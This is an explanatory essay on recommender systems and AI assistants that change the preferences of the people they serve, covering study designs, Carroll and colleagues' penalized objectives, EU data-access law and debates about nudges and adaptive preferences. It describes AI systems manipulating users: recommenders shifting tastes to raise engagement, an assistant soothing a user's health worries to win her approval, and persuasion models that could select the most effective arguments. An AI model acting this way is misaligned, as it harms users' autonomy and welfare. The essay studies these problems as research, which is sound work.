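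The difficulty comes from variables that lie on both kinds of path. If Maya likes tonight's film, she may visit more often. More visits mean more clicks, which the objective should include, but they also expose her to more recommendations that change her tastes, an effect the objective should exclude. Designers must therefore calculate the first effect as if she visits more often and the second as if she visits as often as before. No experiment can put her in both conditions at once, so they also have to make assumptions about how the two are related.

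Even the simpler parts of the model need data that ordinary logs lack. In a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post, Holtman discusses a proposal to learn users' original opinions by showing each person only one post. He thinks this could work but would leave so little training data that recommendations might become much worse.

Experiments can supply more evidence, but they also affect the system. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment, explains that temporarily boosting a category of video that a recommender rarely shows produces new evidence about whether users like it. But the recommender also learns from that evidence, so the feed can stay different after the boost ends, and people's later behavior is then no longer a response to the original system.

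Building a model of influence may also require influencing people on purpose. For *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), researchers paid people to talk with an AI system that tried to persuade them, and repeatedly asked them what they believed. A designer could use such a model to estimate what people would have believed without the system, but someone who wanted to change their beliefs could also use it to choose the arguments most likely to work.

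## Study designs that separate learning about people from changing them

Counterfactual rewards and path-specific objectives both require knowing what people would have wanted without the system, which ordinary logs don't record. A study can supply some of this information if researchers vary what people receive independently of their tastes and measure preferences in a way the system doesn't control. No single design removes every kind of influence from the evidence, so a good study usually combines several designs.

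### Recording preferences before exposure

The simplest precaution is to ask people what they like before they start using the system. Comparing Maya's first rating of westerns with her later ones shows whether her liking for them has changed since then, but not what changed it.

In *The Value of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) planned a field experiment on MovieLens that adds random assignment to identify the cause. For each user, the plan takes the 750 films with the highest predicted ratings and puts them in groups of three with similar predictions. One film in each group, chosen at random, never appears in surveys or recommendations. Another can appear only in surveys, and the third can appear in both. When a user logs in, at most once a day, a survey shows her ten films without the site's predicted ratings and asks how she would rate those she hasn't watched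 and how sure she is. The home page then recommends eight films with their predicted ratings, and the next survey asks again about some of the same films.

Asking about a film draws attention to it, so a user may watch it even if the site never recommends it. Comparing the survey-only films with the recommended ones isolates the effect of the recommendation. The repeated survey can also show whether a displayed prediction still affects a user's expectations at her next visit.

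The plan could miss changes in taste for two reasons. Participants must already have rated more than 100 films, so the first survey comes before a particular recommendation but after MovieLens may have shaped their tastes. The plan also uses each person as her own control, comparing films the site recommended to her with films it didn't. If a recommended western makes her fonder of westerns in general, she will also expect more from westerns the site never recommended, and the comparison will miss the change.

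### How a before-and-after comparison can invent a change

In the free-choice experiment, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rank a set of items, choose between two that they ranked close together, and rank the set again. The chosen item usually moves up and the rejected one moves down. For about fifty years, psychologists took this as evidence that choosing something makes people like it more.

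Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change. Suppose that 100 people each rank print A two places above print B. Half of them prefer A by four places and the other half like the two equally, but the first rankings are too rough to show the difference. All 50 who prefer A choose it. The others choose at random, so 25 take A and 25 take B.

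If the second ranking reflects true preferences on average, the 75 people who chose A now rank it 2.67 places ahead of B, up from 2. The 25 who chose B now rank the two prints level, so B has gained two places on A. Averaged over all 100 people, the chosen print has gained one place on the rejected one, although nobody has changed their mind. The gain appears because the analyst sorted people by their choices, which are evidence of what they liked all along.

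To test this, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank fifteen art prints twice. Half the students chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and the other half chose afterward. In the first group, the chosen print gained 2.20 places on the rejected one. In the second group, it gained 1.75 places before the students had made the choice, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, students knew they would receive the print they chose, which gave them more reason to care. The gains were then 1.94 and 0.94 places, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

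The same mistake can produce a wrong baseline. In an earlier study, four-year-olds chose between two of three stickers that they had rated equally, and then between the rejected sticker and the third. They took the rejected sticker 37 percent of the time, and the researchers compared this with a baseline of 50 percent. Chen and Risen point out that the baseline should be closer to 33 percent. Three of the six possible orders of preference fit the first choice, and the rejected sticker ranks above the third in only one of those three.

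Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated but holds in a particular case. The experiments don't depend on the theorem. Choosing also seems to change preferences to some extent. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies (2,191 participants) that had corrected for the problem and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

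A film service would make Brehm's mistake if its engineers looked only at subscribers who accepted a recommended western. Those subscribers probably liked westerns more than their first ratings showed, so their later ratings would rise even if the service had not changed their tastes. The engineers should randomly choose which subscribers get recommendations for westerns, then compare that whole group with all other subscribers, whatever they watched.

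### Holdout groups

A holdout group supplies the comparison that a before-and-after study lacks. The service randomly keeps some new subscribers off its recommender and later measures everyone the same way. Suppose westerns averaged 2 stars in both groups at the start, and a year later they average 2.8 among users and 2.2 in the holdout. The holdout's rise of 0.2 estimates the natural preference shift, and the remaining 0.6 of the users' rise estimates the induced shift. The study can't determine how much of Maya's own change the service caused, because nobody can observe her both with and without the service in the same year.

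Detecting a small shift requires a large holdout group. If individual ratings typically vary by about one star, researchers need around 1,600 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of 0.1 stars. Cancellations can also distort the results. If subscribers without recommendations get bored and cancel more often, those who remain may be unusually keen on films, and comparing only the people who stayed repeats Brehm's mistake.

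The holdout also needs some way to find films. A list of the most popular titles isn't neutral if most subscribers use the recommender, because their choices decide what is popular, and the recommender then influences the holdout indirectly.

When Twitter introduced a home timeline ranked by machine learning in 2016, it left a random 1 percent of accounts on a feed that showed the newest posts first, and it kept this holdout for years. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues used the group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, to study how the ranking affected the reach of politicians' posts. They did not measure what the users in each group wanted. The holdout also wasn't fully isolated from the ranking, because its members still saw posts shared by people whose own timelines the algorithm had ranked.

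Other long company experiments, such as Pandora's advertising test, don't withhold the whole system. They can show how two versions of a service differ in their effects on people, but not how either version changes people compared with no service.

### Random recommendations and hidden predictions

A single page of random recommendations, like the Yahoo front page that Jadidinejad and colleagues studied, removes selective exposure, but it doesn't undo any changes in taste that earlier recommendations caused.

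If a randomly chosen group sees only random pages of films for a long period, starting the day its members join, their tastes develop without a system selecting films for them. The change in their tastes then approximates the natural preference shift, though imperfectly, because random films also affect people. Someone who sees a hundred documentaries she would never have looked for may come to like them.

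Hiding a predicted rating until after Maya has rated the film prevents preference pollution, as long as she hasn't already seen the prediction. It doesn't address selective exposure or an induced shift.

### Withdrawing the system

In a withdrawal study, researchers switch the system off for a random group and observe how their behavior changes. Suppose Maya chose comedies on 75 percent of evenings with the recommender running. If she returns to 50 percent as soon as it stops, the arrangement of the page probably caused the increase. If she stays at 75 percent, the service may have given her a lasting taste for comedy, or she may have developed it on her own. Withdrawal can't distinguish between these explanations because it removes only the effects that need the system to keep running.

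The system may also keep influencing people after it is withdrawn, through things like saved lists or, in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, the accounts they followed. If people don't change after withdrawal, that is therefore weak evidence that the system had no effect. Researchers can learn more by comparing the group that lost the system with people who never had it.

### Combining the designs

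Together, these designs can separate the causes of an inflated rating. In the invented example below, a service has recommended westerns to viewers like Maya for a year.

| Evidence about westerns | Average rating | What accounts for the drop to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings in the service's ordinary log | 3.6 | Selective exposure (0.5) |
| Randomly chosen westerns, predictions displayed | 3.1 | Preference pollution (0.3) |
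| Randomly chosen westerns, predictions hidden | 2.8 | Induced preference shift (0.6) |
| The same test in the holdout group | 2.2 | Natural preference shift (0.2) |
| The same test on everyone before the service began | 2.0 | |

An engineer with only the log would overestimate how much the holdout group likes westerns by 1.4 stars. Propensity weighting could remove the first 0.5 stars of that error if the engineer knew the probabilities, but removing the next two parts requires an experiment.

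### Scoring a policy by preferences formed under other policies

Engineers normally score a recommender by how much its own users like what it shows them. A recommender that has made its users fond of westerns then gets full credit for showing them westerns. The alternative is to ask how much people would value the films they chose under one recommender if they had been using a different one.

Suppose viewers initially rate westerns 2 stars, but would rate them 4.5 after a year of watching westerns and 2.2 after a year of watching random films. They rate comedies 3.5 throughout. A policy that shows only westerns beats one that shows only comedies by 4.5 to 3.5 when its own users judge. The westerns policy loses by 2.2 to 3.5 when viewers who watched random films judge, and by 2 to 3.5 according to the viewers' initial preferences.

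| Design | What it removes or measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences recorded before exposure | Provides a starting point | The cause of any later change, and influence from before the first survey |
| Holdout group | Separates induced from natural shifts, on average | Influence that reaches the holdout through other people or the catalogue |
| Random recommendations | Removes selective exposure | Earlier changes in taste |
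| Hidden predictions | Removes preference pollution | Selective exposure and induced shifts |
| Withdrawal | Removes effects that need the system to keep running | Lasting induced shifts, which look natural |
| Scoring by preferences formed under other policies | Removes a policy's credit for preferences it created | Errors in estimating the other preferences |

A company could do this scoring with real groups by asking people in the holdout to rate what the recommender's users chose. But it would first have to run every candidate policy, including the harmful ones, on real people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating the preferences before deployment instead.

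### A model of changing preferences

Their method starts from logs of the pages that users saw and the items they chose. It represents a user's preferences at step $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$, and an item as a similar list $x$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the item's value to her, written $x^{\top}u_t$. The choice model is a version of the logit:

$$P(x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta\, x^{\top} u_t}$$

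Here $s_t$ is the page, and $P(s_t = x)$ is the share of it that item $x$ takes up. This term adjusts for what is on the page, so the model won't infer a preference for comedy just because the page is full of comedies.

A neural network uses a user's history to estimate her preferences at the next step. The choice model then converts that estimate into a probability for each item on the next page. Because the training data don't include the preferences themselves, training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices users made.

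To predict the effect of a new policy, the method simulates a user one step at a time:

1. Estimate her next preferences from her history so far.
2. Let the new policy fill a page.
3. Draw a choice from that page with the choice model.
4. Add the page and the choice to her history, and repeat.

Averaging many such runs gives an estimate of how preferences would develop under a policy that nobody has deployed.

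The method needs a model of how people choose that comes from outside the data. Carroll and colleagues argue that it is probably too difficult to learn from choices alone both how people choose and how their preferences change. In their simulation, a somewhat wrong choice model made the results only slightly worse. It also made held-out choices harder to predict, which could alert engineers to the error.

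### Natural shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues would ideally define a natural preference shift as the one a user would undergo if she knew about all the available content and had full control over how her tastes develop. No such user exists, so they approximate it with the shift that occurs under random recommendations.

They treat two sets of preferences as *safe*, meaning that a policy which stays close to them is unlikely to do much harm. One is the user's initial preferences, and the other is her preferences after a natural shift. The distance between a policy $\pi$ and a safe standard is

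$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top}u_t^{\pi} - x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the item that she chooses under the policy, $u_t^{\pi}$ is what she wants after living with the policy, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what she would want under the safe standard. In the example of the westerns, the distance per film is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 by initial preferences and 4.5 − 2.2 = 2.3 by natural ones. The distance is small when both versions of the user would value her choices about equally, even if their tastes differ in other ways.

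The penalized objective averages engagement as scored by current, initial and naturally shifted preferences. This is the same as taking current engagement and subtracting a third of each distance. The westerns then score (4.5 + 2 + 2.2)/3 = 2.9, and the comedies score higher, at 3.5.

Carroll and colleagues don't claim safe shifts are the best ones. The penalty also applies to harmless or welcome changes that nobody has listed as safe, such as a listener coming to like good music through recommendations.

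### What the simulation found

The method was tested on simulated users because nobody can check an estimate against a real person's true preferences. The simulation represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, and nearly all users started near the same point. Users tended to adopt preferences that would make them enjoy the recommendations they expected more. They also chose more consistently when their preferences were in certain parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences there.

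The table shows the total engagement each policy earned per user, evaluated under three sets of preferences. In these runs, the policies trained directly on the simulated users.

| Preferences used to judge | Short horizon | Long horizon | Short horizon, penalized | Long horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Naturally shifted | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

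Long-horizon training scores higher than short-horizon training on current engagement, the usual standard (7.49 to 5.71), but lower when judged by what users wanted at the start (−0.08 to 1.99). The long-horizon policy had driven users' preferences toward one spot on the circle. Short-horizon training moved them in the same direction, but less.

With the penalty, the long-horizon policy scored 6.21 by initial preferences, which isn't surprising because it was trained on that score. The drop in current engagement is more informative. Engagement fell about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is lower than even the unpenalized short-horizon policy achieved. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

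The short-horizon policy earned more current engagement with the penalty than without it, which seems odd. A short-horizon system ignores how the page it shows now will change people's later preferences, so its total engagement over many steps is partly accidental. The paper describes its behavior under the penalty as "somewhat arbitrary".

The simulation shows that the usual score can rank policies in the wrong order and that a penalty can correct this when the true preferences are available. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which changing people would be advantageous.

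### How a user model can bring the circle back

A company would have to train and judge policies using the learned user model instead of true preferences. Carroll and colleagues also tested this setup. The totals below add the three scores for each long-horizon policy.

| Policy | Where it trained | True total | Total according to the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | On the simulated users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
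| Penalized | On the simulated users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Unpenalized | Inside the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalized | Inside the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The learned model correctly ranked both penalized policies above both unpenalized ones, although it reversed the order of the two penalized policies, whose true totals were close. It also greatly overestimated the unpenalized policies' totals. The method is meant to estimate what people would have wanted without the system, and the model's largest errors were in these natural preferences. For the unpenalized policy trained inside the model, it estimated a score of 1.48 under naturally shifted preferences, but the true score was −1.83.

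These logs were favorable because they came from a mixture of policies. Suppose instead that a real service has shown westerns to everyone and that everyone has grown fonder of them. The log would fit both a model in which the recommendations caused the change and one in which it came with the passage of time. The second model would predict that viewers come to like westerns even under random recommendations, so it would count the service's influence as a natural shift. The penalty would then favor a policy that kept showing westerns.

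Users may also have changed before the log begins. Carroll and colleagues describe a second network that estimates a user's initial preferences from her later behavior, then simulates how her history would have gone under another policy. But the data don't include these alternative histories, so the network can't train on them.

They suggest that accurate predictions of behavior can give engineers confidence in the user model. If that behavior comes from the same influenced log, the check is again circular. A stronger test would use the model to predict how preferences will develop in a holdout or randomly served group, before it is trained on any data from that group. In the simulation, the model roughly predicted how preferences would develop under random recommendations, but no one has shown that it would do so with real people.

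### When comparison groups influence each other

A holdout works best when the system doesn't influence its members, even indirectly. If Maya comes to like westerns because of the system's recommendations, she may invite a friend from the holdout to watch one. Suppose the service raises its users' rating of westerns by 0.6 stars, and conversations with those users raise the holdout's rating by 0.2. Comparing the two groups would then show a difference of only 0.4 stars. To limit this influence, researchers can assign whole groups of friends or whole towns instead of individuals, but the estimates become less precise because there are fewer independent units to compare.

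Creators also adapt to recommendations, but a trial on 1 percent of subscribers is too small to change what studios make. If the service then recommends westerns to everyone, studios may make more and better ones, and viewers may like westerns for a reason the trial could not have detected. A holdout that continues after the launch doesn't solve this, because its members choose from the same changed catalogue. To measure the full effect, researchers would have to vary the recommendation policy between markets large enough to influence studios and separate enough not to share films, and few such markets exist.

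In some populations, everyone has already been exposed to recommenders. Even a new subscriber to a streaming service has probably used similar services, watched films made for them and talked with people who use them. Researchers can still assign such people to different recommendation policies and see how their preferences diverge afterwards, but they can't learn what these people would have preferred if recommenders had never existed.

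### Access to platform data under EU law

Outsiders can run some experiments without a company's help, such as reordering feeds with a browser extension or paying people to change a setting. They usually can't see data from the experiments the company has already run on millions of users. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 European Union law on online platforms, lets vetted researchers apply for this and other non-public data from platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU.

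The detailed rules took effect on October 29, 2025, according to Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission. Tech Policy Press noted that the draft rules explicitly mentioned A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives users different versions of a service. Data from a long A/B test could directly show whether the service had changed users' preferences, if the company also recorded something that its ranking did not control, such as survey answers.

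By December 2026 this route had produced little. National regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, and were still assessing them (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). None had been approved by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Researchers must apply separately for each platform, and Ireland's regulator handles most of the large ones. Companies must also publish catalogues of the data they hold, but these were still superficial, so it was hard for researchers to know what to request.

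The research must also concern a "systemic risk". *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) includes harm to civic debate, elections and mental well-being among these risks. A study of whether a feed changes political attitudes would fit easily, but a study of whether a film service makes people fond of westerns might not. Article 40 covers access to data, so researchers can use it to request the results of a holdout that a company has kept, but not to make a company start one.

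The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act in August 2026, and OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the additional duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Researchers may then be able to request data on how changes to an assistant affect its users.

The largest services must also offer at least one recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Its users are an imperfect holdout group because they choose the option themselves, so they may differ from other users in ways that also affect their preferences. Many will also have used the profiled version first. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), a platform should stop collecting data to profile people while this option is on.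 That protects users' privacy, but it means researchers will probably have to ask them what they prefer.

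## Which preferences should count when people have changed

In the invented study of a film service, viewers rated westerns 2.0 stars before the service began. A year later, the service's users rated them 2.8 and the holdout group rated them 2.2. Suppose documentaries would get 2.5 in every case. The service should recommend westerns if it goes by what its users want now, but documentaries if it goes by what they wanted at the start or what they would want now without the service. A larger or longer study would not settle which of these preferences the service should be judged by, because the service's effect is already known and the remaining question is one of value.

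### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system that can change the person it serves. The objectives differ mainly in which version of the person's preferences they use to score each step.

| Objective | What the system maximizes | Appeal | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The sum of all steps, each scored by the person's preferences at that step | The person living through a moment judges it | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
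| Final reward | The same sum, with every step scored by her preferences at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Turns Bob into one even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The same sum, scored by her preferences at the start | Changing her preferences cannot change the scoring | Keeps a would-be poet in a life he dislikes |
| Natural shifts reward | The same sum, with each step scored by the preferences she would have had by then without the system | Leaves room for ordinary growth | The poet again, and clickbait |
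| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave her preferences to develop as they would have anyway | Rules out influence altogether | Stops a tutor from interesting a pupil in anything new |
| Myopic reward | The next step only, scored by her present preferences | Gives no credit for later effects | Clickbait |
| Privileged reward | The sum, scored by one reward function that the designer considers correct | Works if the designer chose well | The poet, if the designer chose his ambition |
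| ParetoUD | No single sum: the policy must do at least as well as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have | Leaves no version of her worse off | Often permits only inaction |

Another of their examples also shows a problem with real-time reward. A person gives 5 points to a step in which the system leaves her alone and 0 to a step in which it influences her. Once influenced, she gives 25 points to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. She prefers to be left alone both before and after the change. Yet over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50 points, while influencing her nine times and then stopping earns 185, because she scores everything higher after the change. As in Bob's case, the total means little unless a point is worth the same before and after the change.

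A less obvious problem with myopic reward is that a system can optimize over a longer period than its designers realize. Some recommenders choose one item at a time by predicting a long-term measure, such as how long the user will keep watching. Each retraining updates these predictions to reflect what tends to follow each choice, including the effects of the system's own later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole period. They add that real services may change too much for this to happen fully.

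### The would-be poet

Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences can favor clickbait over news, even though it seems the safest choice because the system gains nothing by changing the standard. In the earlier example, ten steps of clickbait score 30 by a trusting user's initial preferences and ten steps of news score 20, but the clickbait is worth only 12 when each step is scored by her preferences at the time. Natural shifts reward has the same problem, because she would have kept trusting the service without the clickbait.

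A second case, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man named Derek who wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He never gets started, although his AI assistant could motivate him. If he did become a poet, he would hate it. By his initial preferences, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep pushing, even though he would by then score each further step at −10. His hatred of poetry would be a side effect of the life his initial preferences favor, not something the system has an incentive to cause.

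Final reward leads to an odder result. The best policy keeps Derek writing until the last step and then lets him stop, because his old ambition then returns and he approves of all the poetry he wrote.

The initial preferences are not clearly wrong here, since many people knowingly accept unhappiness for the sake of a vocation, and Derek said in advance that happiness was not the point. The stronger objection to using them is that the assistant would keep pushing him after he had tried the life and wanted to leave it. A friend who had encouraged him to begin would probably take his change of mind seriously.

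Relying on initial preferences can also lock in a change that has already happened. If engineers first learn Bob's reward after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the best policy under that reward keeps him one. If he recovers by chance, the policy makes him a conspiracy theorist again. Periodic retraining doesn't necessarily help, because each time the engineers consult Bob, he asks the system to continue as before.

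### Requiring every version of the person to agree

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal for avoiding the choice between these standards. They call a policy $\pi$ *unambiguously desirable* if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as scored by the person in state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. A state is reachable if at least one policy could produce it. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one reward function without being worse by another.

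The standard can permit influence. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an assistant could persuade her of either. She would be glad of whichever career she ended up in, and all three versions of her (undecided, cook and teacher) agree that staying stuck is worst, so the standard permits either kind of persuasion. It doesn't determine which to choose, and it avoids comparing the strength of different versions' preferences.

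Such agreement is rare. The original Bob objects to every step of influence, so any influence fails by his reward function, however much the changed Bob would like it. The changed Bob objects just as strongly to inaction, but his objection has no effect because inaction is the benchmark and so always passes.

The requirement can also become stricter as a system becomes more capable, since a system that can produce more states of mind has more reward functions to satisfy. Suppose a therapy assistant could, if it behaved badly enough, make a patient hostile to all therapy. Because that state is reachable, the hostile patient's preferences count, and they can rule out a helpful policy even if the assistant would never make anyone hostile.

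Kanwal and Tran object that a standard that inaction always meets will often favor inaction in practice. Carroll and colleagues accept that the standard may be too cautious, but suggest that if no other option meets it, designers might ask whether to build the system at all. For many services, it is also unclear what counts as inaction. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and describe that choice as somewhat arbitrary.

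### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers and economists faced this problem long before recommenders existed. In *Sour grapes*, an essay first published in 1982, Jon Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should be the measure of justice when those wants "may be shaped by a process that preempts the choice". The title refers to the fable in which a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If satisfaction is all that matters, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster calls preferences formed this way *adaptive preferences*.

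Selective exposure could produce adaptive preferences in much the same way. If Maya's service never shows her a documentary, she may stop thinking of herself as someone who watches them, and she would then say in a survey that she is satisfied with what she gets.

Not all adaptation is suspect, though. A dancer who can no longer dance after an injury may come to love teaching, and few people would tell her she is deceiving herself. One difference may be that the fox doesn't know why his wants have changed, while the dancer may have deliberately looked for something else to care about. Another way to separate the cases is to ask the person whether she endorses her new preference after thinking about it.

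### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein make people's own verdicts central, saying that nudges should make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". A *nudge* changes how options are arranged without removing any, for example by putting fruit ahead of cake in a cafeteria.

The economist Robert Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argues that the book switches between two meanings of the phrase. One refers to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, which would reveal their *latent preferences*. Sugden objects that this assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, surrounded by an error-prone psychology, and that nobody has an independent way to tell which choices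 are mistakes. Cafeteria customers, for example, choose differently when the display changes. If they would do so even without making errors, there is no single error-free choice for the cafeteria to aim at. Reward learning often relies on a similar picture, in which random error obscures a fixed reward beneath behavior.

The other meaning covers people who know they are acting against their own judgment. Thaler once removed a bowl of cashews from a dinner party because his guests were spoiling their appetites, and they thanked him. Sugden agrees that these guests were better off as judged by themselves. But a man who eats fatty food for years believing it is harmless is not acting against his own judgment, so a nudge toward salad replaces his judgment with someone else's.

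Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, replies that the test was meant to limit what paternalists may do, not to escape the charge of paternalism. He also thinks self-control problems are common. In a quick online survey of about 200 people, 70 percent agreed that they had at least some such problem. Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, responds that the question was very easy to agree with and began with "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He would rather see how many people use tools that restrain them. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users gave gamblers a button to lock themselves out, and they locked about 3,000 accounts a week.

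The distinction matters for an assistant that takes instructions over months. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. Refusing helps her if she still regards the first instruction as her better judgment but overrides her if she has changed her mind, and she could use exactly the same words in either case.

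### When the system produces the approval

The test is weakest when people had no clear preference beforehand. Sunstein imagines a woman named Mary who is enrolled by default in a cheap "Bronze" health plan. She prefers Bronze and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world, the default is an expensive "Gold" plan with better coverage, and she prefers Gold. Each default makes her better off as judged by herself, so we cannot use her approval to choose between them.

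Sunstein accepts this. He says that choosing between the defaults requires looking directly at Mary's welfare or at what informed people pick when they choose actively. He maintains that approval still rules out some options, because a cafeteria whose customers disliked the salads would fail the test. He also admits that it is not entirely comforting if a nudge passes by changing what people want, and he recalls the last lines of Orwell's *1984*, in which the broken hero loves Big Brother.

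Mary's approval is flawed in the same way as a circular validation score, because she would have approved just as much if the default had been different. A system trained to maximize approval could exploit this. In a second version of Alice's story, her assistant learns in training that soothing her worries about her health leads to more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly, but she feels no guilt and is truly satisfied. If interviewed at that point, she would say that the assistant had served her well.

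Sugden adds that approval after a nudge may not last. In another of Sunstein's examples, Thomas agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing. Shortly before surgery, he might read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. On Sugden's view, the doctor changed the context of Thomas's choice, not his preference. This suggests checking approval by asking people again later, with the options framed the other way and the system out of sight. If their approval disappears, it depended on the framing. The system may still have caused approval that lasts, because it could have produced a lasting change in what people prefer.

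### Judging how the change came about

Carroll and colleagues give a reason to look beyond preferences altogether. Their second example has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want any nudges. Once energized, she wants the trainer to always nudge her, even when she is tired. Many people would leave Bob alone but would at least consider nudging Diana. Any rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, so if they really differ, the difference must lie in something the numbers don't measure.

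One obvious criterion is how the change came about. Nora Ammann, in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, argues that people's values can genuinely change, that only some of these changes are legitimate, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate ones nor prevent the legitimate ones. She compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he goes to concerts and listens attentively until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members. Finley watches whatever a recommender offers, which includes a lot of jazz, and after a few weeks is obsessed with it.

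Ammann proposes judging a change by how far the person directed it and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel passes this test and Elsa fails it, without anyone having to decide whether loving jazz is good. Finley falls in between. No one forced him to watch, but he never set out to like jazz, and the service had commercial reasons to hold his attention.

One can divide such a test into three conditions, and the experiments described earlier show that each is harder to meet than it sounds. First, the change should come through reasons, and those reasons have to be true, because in the persuasion trials the methods that made language models more convincing also made their factual claims less accurate. Second, people should know that the system is influencing them, and Maya doesn't know this if the service never discloses it. Third, they should be able to refuse the influence.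 On X, people who switched off the algorithm kept following the accounts it had led them to, so a switch that only stops future influence may leave much of the past influence in place.

These conditions are practical because outsiders can check a system's claims, disclosures and controls without first knowing what anyone truly values. But a strict version would rule out a lot of ordinary life, since people pick up tastes from friends, parents and advertising without planning to. Ammann also accepts that her standard would forbid some changes for the better, such as making everyone peaceful at the press of a button without asking them.

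*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) shows why engineers can't ignore the issue. When people's moral judgments drift during a study, engineers can give some answers more weight than others, which suits a legitimate change, or treat the variation as noise, which suits random inconsistency. To choose between these methods, they need to know why the judgments changed, and they can't learn that from the judgments alone.

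### Five limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran turn ideas of this kind into five limits on how a system may change a person while it tries to serve her:

- *Inner coherence*: it should not set her immediate wants against her goals, her sense of who she is or her deeper values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: looking back, she should not regret how things went.
- *Bounded influence*: it should not move her preferences too far or too fast.
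- *Epistemic integrity*: it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate where her preferences depend on them.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

They define bounded influence by comparing the system's policy $\pi$ with a baseline $\pi_0$. With $\theta_t$ for her preferences at time $t$ and $d$ for a measure of distance, the influence at time $t$ is

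$$\Delta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

The designer limits both $\Delta(t)$ at every moment and its total over time. Because the formula compares averages, it can miss some kinds of influence. If $\theta_t$ is a position on a left-right scale, a system equally likely to push Maya to either extreme would count as having no influence, because her average position would not move.

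Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as Alice's second story, because she judges the outcome by the preferences she holds at the end. The other limits are meant to stop the system from manipulating her into endorsing it. How well they do this depends on the thresholds. Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave the thresholds and the choice of baseline open, and they present the five limits as one possible set.

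### The danger of freezing people

To avoid influencing people, a system might keep serving the preferences they used to have, but this may stop them from developing new ones.

One way to allow for growth is to assume that people have fixed desires and gradually learn what they are. A system could then aim at what they would want if fully informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that this leaves out genuine changes of value, in which even a person's informed preferences shift through gradual drift, a decision to change or a transformative experience.

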